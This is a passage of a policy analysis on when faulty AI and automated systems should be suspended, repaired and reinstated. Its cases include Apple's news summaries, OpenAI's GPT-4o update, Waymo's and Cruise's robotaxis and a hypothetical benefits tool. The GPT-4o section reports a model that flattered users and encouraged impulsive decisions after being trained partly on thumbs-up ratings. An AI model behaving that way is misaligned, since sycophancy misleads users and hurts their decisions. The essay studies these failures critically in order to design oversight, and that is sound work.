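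The summaries returned in a test version of Apple's software on 22 July 2025, about six months after the suspension. Apple said it had improved them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Users could choose whether to have summaries for news apps, and the summaries appeared in italics with a label. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* adds that the software included a way to report concerns and a red warning that summaries might change a headline's meaning. These changes make errors easier to recognise and report, but do not show that errors have become rarer.

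### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

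The response was fast, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because standard tests looked good and most signals from a small trial with users were positive. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, which it believes helped cause the problem. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release.

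The rollback restored a usable service before OpenAI fully understood the cause. To prevent a repeat, the company promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try certain models before release, and to block a release if testers raise concerns, even when the quantitative results are good.

### Starbucks's stock-counting tool

Starbucks announced in September 2025 that it was introducing an AI tool to count milk, syrups and other drink ingredients in its North American shops. Workers complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk and sometimes failed to recognise products at all, according to SAN. The company scrapped the tool in May 2026 and told Fortune (2026) that this was an operational decision to use a single counting method.

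Starbucks staff went back to counting by hand, as they already did for other goods. The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in* quotes an internal memo telling them to count milk the same way as everything else. Starbucks already had a fallback in regular use, which must have made it easier to decide to withdraw the tool. Miscounting milk is also a minor error, so spending nine months trying to make the tool work was less troubling than it would have been in a hospital.

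### Would a preset threshold have helped?

No public account of the four cases mentions a suspension threshold set in advance. Michigan's score of 6 determined when to alert staff about a patient, not when to stop using the model. OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, so it could hardly have set a limit for it.

Michigan's problem would have been the easiest to catch with a numerical limit. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off alerts stayed between 9% and 10% for the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. It rose to 11% in the second week after that case, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. A limit of 12% would have given a warning up to a week before Michigan switched the alerts off.

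That limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and the figures are averages that may not match Michigan's own. More alerts also don't necessarily mean more errors. The hospital should have reviewed a sample of alerts as soon as such a limit was crossed, without stopping them automatically.

These cases don't show how common preset thresholds are, because a company that quietly stops a system at an agreed limit attracts less attention than one that acts after weeks of complaints.

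### What evidence should allow a return

The evidence needed to bring a system back should depend on why the office stopped it. After a suspected false alarm, a second, larger audit may be enough. If an update caused the problem, the office can return to the previous version once it has confirmed that version still works on current claims. If the claims changed, the old test results no longer apply and the provider may need to retrain the tool. After a repair to a recurring error, the office needs proof from fresh claims that the repair works, and a check for side effects.

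If nobody has found the cause, a few good weeks are weak evidence that the tool is reliable again, because the conditions that produced the errors may not have recurred. The office could bring the tool back only for claims that staff can check easily.

A suspended system should not return to service just because a set time has passed. Stock market halts end after 15 minutes because their purpose is to give traders time to assess the situation, and there is usually nothing to repair. Even so, the exchanges hold an auction to set an opening price before normal trading resumes.

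The provider should supply evidence but not decide whether the tool returns, since it loses money while the tool is off. The manager responsible for the backlog has a similar conflict of interest, so someone else in the office should approve the return and record the reasons. The office should also set a date by which it will reinstate the tool, replace it or give it up, so that a temporary suspension doesn't continue by default.

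The exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any market-wide halt. They also review market falls of more than 5% that do not trigger a halt. The benefits office could likewise review near misses, because its records might show that the limit was too high.

### Returning in stages

A tool that has just failed is more likely to fail again than one with a good record, so it needs more checking. Suppose the repair didn't work and the tool still has a 2% error rate. Staff using the betting test described earlier would need to check about 765 decisions to find out. If they check one decision in 20, the tool will have made about 15,300 decisions by then, including about 306 errors. If they check half of its decisions, it will have made about 1,530, including about 31 errors.

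The office can arrange the return around its staff's capacity of 2,000 claims a week, assuming that checking a claim takes as long as deciding it:

| Stage | Claims the tool decides each week | Claims staff decide | Tool decisions staff check | Weekly change in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent test | None, but it processes copies | 2,000 | None separately, as a program compares the results | +8,000 |
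| Small return | 2,000 simple claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | +7,000 |
| All simple claims | 9,000 | 1,000 complex claims | 1,000 | 0 |
| Full return | 10,000 | 1,500 from the backlog | 500 | −1,500 |

The suspension is the best time for a silent test, because staff are already deciding claims without the tool. One week gives 2,000 comparisons, four times as many as the usual audit. If the office passes the tool only when it makes 28 errors or fewer, it has about a 3% chance of rejecting a tool with a 1% error rate, and about the same chance of accepting one with a 2% rate.

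These figures hold only if the 2,000 claims are selected at random. If staff take the most urgent cases first, the test will cover only those. A random selection would include only about eight claims from people who changed jobs mid-month, so the office should test the repair for doubled wages separately.

The backlog grows almost as fast during the small return as during a full stop, so the small return should last only long enough to reveal problems that a silent test can't, such as letters going to the wrong people. Once the tool handles all the simple claims, the backlog stops growing and staff still have time for twice the usual number of checks.

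If the tool fails at any stage, the office should return it to the previous stage, or switch it off if the errors are severe. As with the original threshold, the office should agree on the limits for each stage in advance.

Even after the tool is fully back in service, staff working alone would need about 21 weeks to clear a backlog of 32,000 claims. The tool could probably decide them all overnight, but at a 2% error rate it would make 640 wrong decisions before anyone had checked any of them. It would be safer to give the tool the old claims in batches and check a sample of each batch before sending the letters.

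## What happened when robotaxis repeated the same errors?

Waymo's robotaxis repeated errors that the company thought it had fixed. They kept passing stopped school buses after a software update, and they drove into closed freeway lanes again after a recall. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways, although the latest incidents had caused no crashes and Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Three years earlier, when Cruise's cars kept blocking traffic, the state had no power to impose such a partial ban. It could only negotiate with the company or shut it down.

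### Cruise and the all-or-nothing permit

Robotaxis have carried passengers in California since 2021, mostly in San Francisco, and some have stopped in the road and blocked traffic. In January 2023 the city's transport authority opposed expanding the service of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It cited emergency calls about blockages that had lasted from minutes to hours. The authority thought most such stops went unreported, partly because few people are out late at night to notice them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes this dispute and what followed.

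In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a commercial robotaxi service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a separate agency that issues permits for driverless cars, could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permits. It considered either step too drastic, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

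A smaller robotaxi fleet causes fewer incidents, but each remaining car is as likely to freeze as before. Even if cutting the fleet halved the number of blocked intersections, the fault would remain when the fleet grew again.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained its permit to drive without a person at the wheel. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise, and the robotaxi service did not return.

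The suspension followed one severe event and a dispute about honesty, while the repeated blockages had led only to a negotiated cut. California had treated another company, Pony.ai, similarly. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Federal investigators found that the software could mistake a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. This mistake had shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and by late 2022 the DMV had let it drive again with a safety driver.

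By June 2026 the DMV had acted against only these two companies, according to the California State Assembly, and in both cases a crash came first. A regulator whose mildest formal power is to halt operations entirely has good reason to tolerate repeated minor failures.

### A software update and the school buses

Waymo traced its cars' errors around school buses to a software update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release, dated 20 August 2025, reached most cars in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The feature itself had not changed, so testing only the new predictions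 might not have revealed the problem.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passed it. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release an urgent fix, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The cars stayed in service throughout the 56 days between the first known case and the end of the installation.

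The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record illegal passing, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district's lawyer complained that five of the 19 occurred after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

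Those five violations do not prove that the fix failed, because Waymo wrote its letter on the day installation began and some cars did not have the new software until 17 November. The district could not tell which version a passing car was running. But whether the fix had failed or had not yet been installed made little difference to the district, since Waymo had offered reassurance before finishing the repair.

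The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students travel to and from school. Topka (2025), the head of defect investigations at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to, whether it had developed a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall in early December but refused to suspend service around schools. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

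### What a recall changes

In a US vehicle recall, the manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and provides a remedy. A recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road. All 3,067 vehicles in Waymo's recall had received the update more than three weeks before the company filed the report on 10 December. Waymo owns the cars, so it did not need to notify customers or involve garages.

The filing therefore did not change how the cars drove, but it recorded the defect, what Waymo had done about it and the date the work was complete. NHTSA could later compare incidents before and after that date.

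Recall reports also leave much to the company's judgement. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the report does not give those rates or Waymo's own. It counts 12 traffic tickets related to the fault. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations in Austin and another six in Atlanta. These counts can all be correct, because not every violation leads to a ticket, and Waymo counted only tickets it linked to this fault.

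### The remote worker who answered "No"

The violations continued after the recall. By late January 2026, Austin had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends improvements, had opened its own investigation by then.

One of the new cases had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up students on a wide street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out the preliminary findings:

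1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. The remote worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the human driver behind it followed.

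The car's behavior was the same as in the earlier errors, but this time the software had stopped correctly before a person gave it wrong information. The November update changed the software's priorities, so it could not have prevented this. Waymo would have to fix how its remote staff see and answer such questions, or program the car to wait as long as it detects an extended stop arm, regardless of what the staff answer.

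The incident also supports part of Waymo's defence. Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus within a short time, so replacing the robotaxi with a human driver would not necessarily have protected the students. Whether stopping Waymo's cars during school hours would have made students safer depends on how often robotaxis and human drivers each pass stopped buses. Waymo has claimed that its cars do so less often, but its recall report does not give the numbers. Until Waymo could show them, a pause of a few hours a day was a modest request, and its refusal looked worse after the violations that followed.

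### The federal check on the repair

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the update, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. The same source adds that the total is not public and that a query is not a finding.

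"A majority" is hard to interpret without that total. The fault had existed for only about two months when Waymo finished the repair, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period after it. Suppose it counted 20 before the repair was complete and 30 over the next eight months. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to fewer than four. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Even so, 30 more incidents would mean the problem was far from solved, and NHTSA is right to ask what caused them.

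Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited, as in the first case Waymo found. Schools also close for much of the summer, so its cars would probably have met fewer buses. Waymo could make a stronger case by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars had met since March and how many they had passed.

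### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars entered closed roads or lanes at least 24 times:

| Dates in 2026 | Incursions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles |
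| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Waymo narrowed the area where its cars could drive |
| 9 November | Three | Waymo added more limits, and on 11 November California barred driverless freeway operation |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones that the road authorities had planned. The company's remedy included making its cars more aware of freeway closures. A month later in the Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

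Better information about planned closures would not necessarily stop a car from driving between cones, so Waymo could reasonably have treated the May incidents as a new fault. A road worker would probably have considered them a repeat of the earlier error. The benefits office had the same grouping problem with its doubled wages. Here, the grouping determines whether the April repair counts as having failed or as having addressed a different fault.

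Waymo's safety committee met the day after the main incidents in Phoenix and the day after those in the Bay Area, and restricted freeway driving each time. The June recall went further than the April changes. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more if a car entered a zone anyway.

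The company began installing the update on 16 June and started resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car received it. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides were returning more widely by the end of July. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) expected them back in the Bay Area within days.

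The new incursions began in October. The latest recall documents list no collisions or injuries, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo tried to contain the problem by adjusting where its cars could operate, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones.

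### California's order of 11 November

The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar driverless cars from every freeway in the state, and announced the order six days later. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of their "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. It cited two incidents in particular, one in which three cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame and another in which a car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

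Part of the DMV's reasoning was that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo extended the pause to freeways in all its other US markets. It kept operating on ordinary streets, where it said it was providing more than half a million trips a week. It also planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Under the order, trips in California may take longer and cost more because the cars can't use freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*.

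On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly at an officer's signal. When passing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo knew of only this one collision from the fault and completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The case shows that a company can find and remove a general fault after a single error, although this repair took about half a year to reach the whole fleet.

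### The rules behind the order

California could impose a freeway ban because it had changed its rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV can now restrict how many cars a company operates, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also limit their hours or require a test driver in the car. In 2023 the department needed Cruise's agreement to cut the company's fleet, but today it could order such a cut.

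A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to it. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV reviews the corrections before deciding, but it has not announced how many miles or construction zones the evidence must cover.

Choosing that amount will be difficult. In October and early November, Waymo's cars had about two incursions a week. At that rate, two weeks of normal driving without an incursion would be fairly strong evidence of an improvement. But the incidents in the latest recall began about two months after Waymo brought back freeway rides more widely. Waymo expanded its California service in August and added freeway rides in Austin in September, so its cars may have encountered more closures or different kinds of closures.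 A test on a fixed set of difficult construction zones chosen by someone outside the company would therefore be better evidence than a few weeks without an incursion.

California has also given police a way to report robotaxis that break traffic laws. An officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company by leaving it in the car with the registration papers or giving it to a company representative. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for these requirements, while the State Assembly's background paper gives 1 January as the start date for the notices.

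These notices could provide a count of recurring errors, but police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on companies to pass on complaints against themselves. A company that fails to do so can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. The notice itself has no set penalty, and the State Assembly considers it unclear what the DMV may do when it receives one. In contrast, a human driver pays a fine for a traffic ticket and can lose their licence after enough violations.

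California has a fixed rule on repeated violations for human drivers but not for robotaxi fleets. Applying the human rule to a fleet would be unfair because a fleet drives far more than one person. In autumn 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week, as much as 8,000 people driving 250 miles each. If a few tickets could suspend the whole fleet, it could lose its permit within days even if it drove much better than those people. A fair limit would have to account for the miles driven or, better still, the number of school buses or construction zones the cars encountered.

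The new rules provide some of this information by requiring companies to report their total miles, driving system failures, and every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The DMV had previously learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news. These reports replace the disengagement figures that Pan and colleagues reanalysed. But the rules do not appear to require companies to count the construction zones their cars pass.

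The state also wanted faster help when many cars fail together, so companies must now answer emergency dispatchers' calls within 30 seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Thousands of cars with the same software may all get stuck at dead traffic lights, whereas human drivers react to them in different ways. But because the cars share software, one good update can also correct all of them.

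### Would a limit on average safety have worked?

Waymo's main defence is its overall record. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and its chief safety officer has claimed they have one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* offers some independent support, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data. Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The analysis did not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

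If California had suspended robotaxis only when they had a higher rate of serious crashes than human drivers, Waymo's rate would have had to rise twentyfold to reach that limit, assuming its figure of 95% fewer serious crashes is right. The incursions reported for October and November would not have raised the rate, because none of them caused a collision. Waymo also reported no collisions from the school bus fault. Neither problem would have led to a suspension before somebody was hurt, and probably not for a long time afterwards.

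Serious crashes are too rare to serve as a quick warning. According to the State Assembly's paper, the crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021 across all companies included only two with deaths and seven with serious injuries.

A broader measure of errors would not have helped much either. Waymo's cars had 11 incursions in the 40 days up to 9 November, or about one for every 260,000 of their almost three million trips. That rate is low partly because most of the trips never came near a closed freeway lane. The figure that matters is the share of closures the cars got wrong, which nobody outside the company can calculate. It would be about 1% if the cars met 1,000 closures and about 0.01% if they met 100,000.

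The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If each incursion had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance that 11 incursions would cause none. The true risk may be far lower, but 11 cases are too few to establish that.

A recurring error can be dangerous even when average performance looks excellent, as with the foster parents' claims at the benefits office. Waymo's recurring errors most endanger road workers and children getting on or off a bus, who do not benefit from a passenger's safer ride.

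Still, the DMV stopped Waymo at its own discretion, citing recurrence, rather than under a fixed rule. It acted seven months after the first Phoenix incursion and almost six months after the first group of incursions that the recall report places in California. A rule barring freeway driving after three new incursions following a repair would have taken effect by 6 November at the latest, since there had been eight by then. It would have prevented the three on 9 November and perhaps several others. But unless someone had first decided which incursions counted as the same error, the rule might also have barred Waymo from freeways for three unrelated mistakes in millions of trips.

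Waymo has a reasonable argument against suspending its service entirely. If its figures are right and passengers switched to cars with human drivers, stopping could cause more serious crashes than it prevented. Waymo also voluntarily paused freeway rides in April and May, and in November it stopped them in states that had not ordered it to. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson described the latest recalls as standard steps in refining the technology as it moves into more complex driving.

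Critics reply that this complex driving is ordinary. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, so a service that cannot reliably detect them was not ready for freeways. It also argues that Waymo is expanding faster than its software can handle new situations. The expansion in August and September, shortly before the incursions resumed, is consistent with that criticism but does not prove it.

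Waymo's crash figures may also be less informative about freeways than about city streets. The company had offered freeway rides for only a year and had halted them more than once, so most of the miles behind its averages probably come from slower roads. A good overall record is a reason to let the cars keep driving on slower roads, but it is weak evidence that they are safe beside a highway crew.

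California's order is consistent with the best evidence on both sides. It removed the cars from the roads where they kept failing and left the rest of the service running. The school bus problem never led to a similar limit, even though Austin had proposed an even narrower one.

A rule on recurrence would not have covered the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, because that happened only once.

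## How could a workable duty be written?

A workable duty would require the deployer to check the system's outputs and suspend it when necessary, and the provider to repair it. Someone whom neither of them chose would verify the repair. The duty would also specify how much checking the deployer must do, because the easiest way to stay below an error limit is to look for fewer errors. General-purpose models need separate rules, since suspending a model that thousands of organisations use could do far more harm than the fault itself.

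### Which systems to cover

A law can list the uses it covers, as the EU's AI Act does, or apply a general test of risk. A list lets companies know in advance whether the duty applies to them, but it leaves out uses nobody had thought of when the legislature wrote it. For a general test, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) suggests asking whether a person doing the same task would face some kind of risk regulation, and what the worst result of using the AI could be. The duty probably wouldn't cover a film recommender, since at worst some customers would cancel their subscriptions. It would cover the benefits tool, because caseworkers have to follow rules when they decide claims.

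But under a general test, each company would first decide for itself whether the duty applied, and US agencies have already taken systems out of federal rules by reclassifying them. A list that the regulator can extend seems safer, if it describes uses rather than products. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take a similar approach, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. They treat several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and involving a person does not change the classification. A provider could not avoid this classification by splitting the benefits tool into an income calculator and an eligibility adviser, or by having a caseworker click "approve".

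### Who must act when the deployer cannot see inside the model

The deployer usually sees the errors, but often only the provider can correct them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues add in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that signs of trouble are often scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and businesses that build on a model, so no one organisation sees them all. A sensible duty would assign each organisation the tasks it can carry out.

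A deployer that cannot inspect the model can still check its outputs, switch it off and report what went wrong. It should not have to explain why the model erred. It needs the provider to supply a version number with every decision, notice of changes, access to the previous version, and a written account of the cause of the error. The law or contract has to demand that account explicitly. Developers hold the most complete data on their own systems but have poor incentives to share some of what they find, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

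Sometimes even the provider cannot find the cause of an error. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes that courts presume a developer negligent if its AI causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The claimant would then not have to prove what happened inside the model. But a provider can follow such a standard and still have a faulty tool. A self-correction duty could use a simpler rule that keeps the affected function off until the provider shows on new cases that the error is gone, whether or not anyone can explain it.

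### A result or a process

The law could require a result, such as an error rate below 2%, or a process of monitoring, correcting and verifying. Requiring a result lets the provider decide how to achieve it, and suits tools with one task and checkable answers. Coglianese and Crum give the example of an AI-assisted braking system, which should pass the same test as any other brakes. For most AI they prefer requiring a process, because regulators cannot foresee everything that might go wrong with such varied and fast-changing technology. They cite studies in which compulsory planning reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness.

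Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes what Spain's AI regulator expects from such a process, including performance indicators, automatic alerts, regular accuracy tests, staff training and a contingency plan. A provider could have all of these and still sell a tool that refuses every foster parent.

Rules that demand a result also have a weakness, because someone has to measure the result honestly. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns against treating such rules as a cure-all and asks legislators to consider how they would enforce each alternative. For the benefits tool, the law can combine both approaches by requiring the process from everyone and adding an error limit wherever staff can work out the right answers.

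### A number, a recurrence or a judgement

A limit on the overall error rate is predictable but can miss a fault that affects a small group. A rule triggered by repeated errors would catch that fault, but it would not have suspended Cruise's driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian, because that was a single incident. An expert's judgement could cover both cases, although an office with a backlog may delay suspending a system.

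The duty can use all three triggers and give them different consequences. A recurring error would suspend the tool only for the affected type of case, while an overall error rate above the threshold would suspend it completely. A named manager could order either kind of suspension after one severe error.

A recurrence rule also has to define how failures are counted. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether a repeated failure is one incident or many remains unsettled in the field. To decide on suspension, the office can count wrong decisions by type of claim. It should act on complaints as well as audits. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

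### Deadlines that someone checks

For incident reports, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests limits that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Correction involves several steps, and they need different limits. These would suit the benefits office:

| Step | Time limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the affected function | 1 working day | A second check confirms the error |
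| Warn other deployers | 2 working days | The provider learns of the suspension |
| Explain the cause, or admit that it is unknown | 10 working days | The provider learns of the suspension |
| Repair the tool | None while the function is off | – |

A deadline for the repair does little good once the errors have stopped reaching people, and it could encourage the provider to rush.

Companies often miss deadlines that nobody enforces. US medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning about them. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million such reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% on time and about 14% late, including 9% that were more than six months late. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted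 for over half of the late reports, so a regulator could have greatly reduced late reporting by pursuing those three.

The study had to rely on the manufacturers' own account of when they learned of each event. For the benefits tool, the clock should start from the office's audit record, which the provider cannot alter. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's draft incident form could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. The office should keep a case open until it has also corrected the old decisions.

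### Who verifies a repair

The provider and the deployer both have reasons to end a suspension early. An outside auditor avoids this problem only if neither of them controls the auditor's income.

The best evidence for this comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, plants with high pollution potential must have outside auditors measure their pollution, and they normally choose and pay the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half of them kept the usual system. For the other half, the experiment changed four things:

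- Chance decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely showed a plant within it. The average price of an audit was less than the estimated cost of doing one properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the readings. The new system made false passes 80% less likely. The plants then reduced their pollution, apparently because they expected the regulator to learn their true pollution levels.

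Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the results do not show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than the quality of an AI system. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that AI changes quickly and that people agree less about what to measure than in medicine or aviation. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a claimant qualified for housing support. But the conflict of interest is the same in both cases, and the random assignment, central fund and repeat checks would be easy to copy.

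Access is the other difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of leading AI companies lack features that are standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that could withstand deception. Verifying a repair to the benefits tool requires only fresh claims with known answers and the ability to run the old and repaired versions on them.

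### Who can order a suspension, and how to appeal

The deployer can act fastest, the provider can switch the tool off for every customer at once, and a regulator is slower but more impartial. Any of the three should be able to stop the tool, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a month of wrong decisions. Restarting it should require more than one signature.

A mistaken suspension costs the provider money, so providers need a quick way to appeal. The tool should stay off during the appeal, because if appealing automatically lifted the suspension, every provider would appeal. But a mistaken suspension that lasted for months could bankrupt a small company, so an independent reviewer should have to decide within ten working days. The reviewer should be able to order a second audit, which will often settle the matter, and to let the tool run under closer supervision if the fallback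 is doing more harm.

The contract also has to specify who pays for a suspension. If the office keeps paying the provider during a suspension that turns out to be a false alarm, the provider has less reason to contest every alarm, but the office has more reason to hesitate before suspending the system.

### General-purpose models

Suppose the benefits tool runs on a language model that 3,000 other organisations use for tasks such as translating menus and writing software. If the model misreads foster parents' claims, suspending it everywhere would interrupt a great deal of unrelated work. The benefits office should stop using it for those claims, and the other customers should carry on.

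A single error limit for the whole model would not make sense. The model might translate very well and read payslips badly, and an average of the two would not show how reliable it is at either. Coglianese and Crum consider performance tests much harder to apply to general-purpose models because their uses vary so much. The provider cannot see every use, and harm can also come from several uses combined. A witness told Canada's parliament that we have little visibility of how different users might combine a system's outputs in harmful ways (openparliament.ca).

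The model's provider should still have to warn customers with similar uses about a fault, announce changes, and keep old versions available long enough for customers to roll back. It should have to withdraw a version from everyone only if customers have no way to avoid the fault and it could do severe harm in almost any use, for example by showing one customer's data to another.

Repairing the model can also be riskier than repairing one product. Retraining the model to read payslips might make it worse at something another customer relies on. Changing the benefits tool's instructions, or adding a check against tax records, would not affect the other 3,000 customers.

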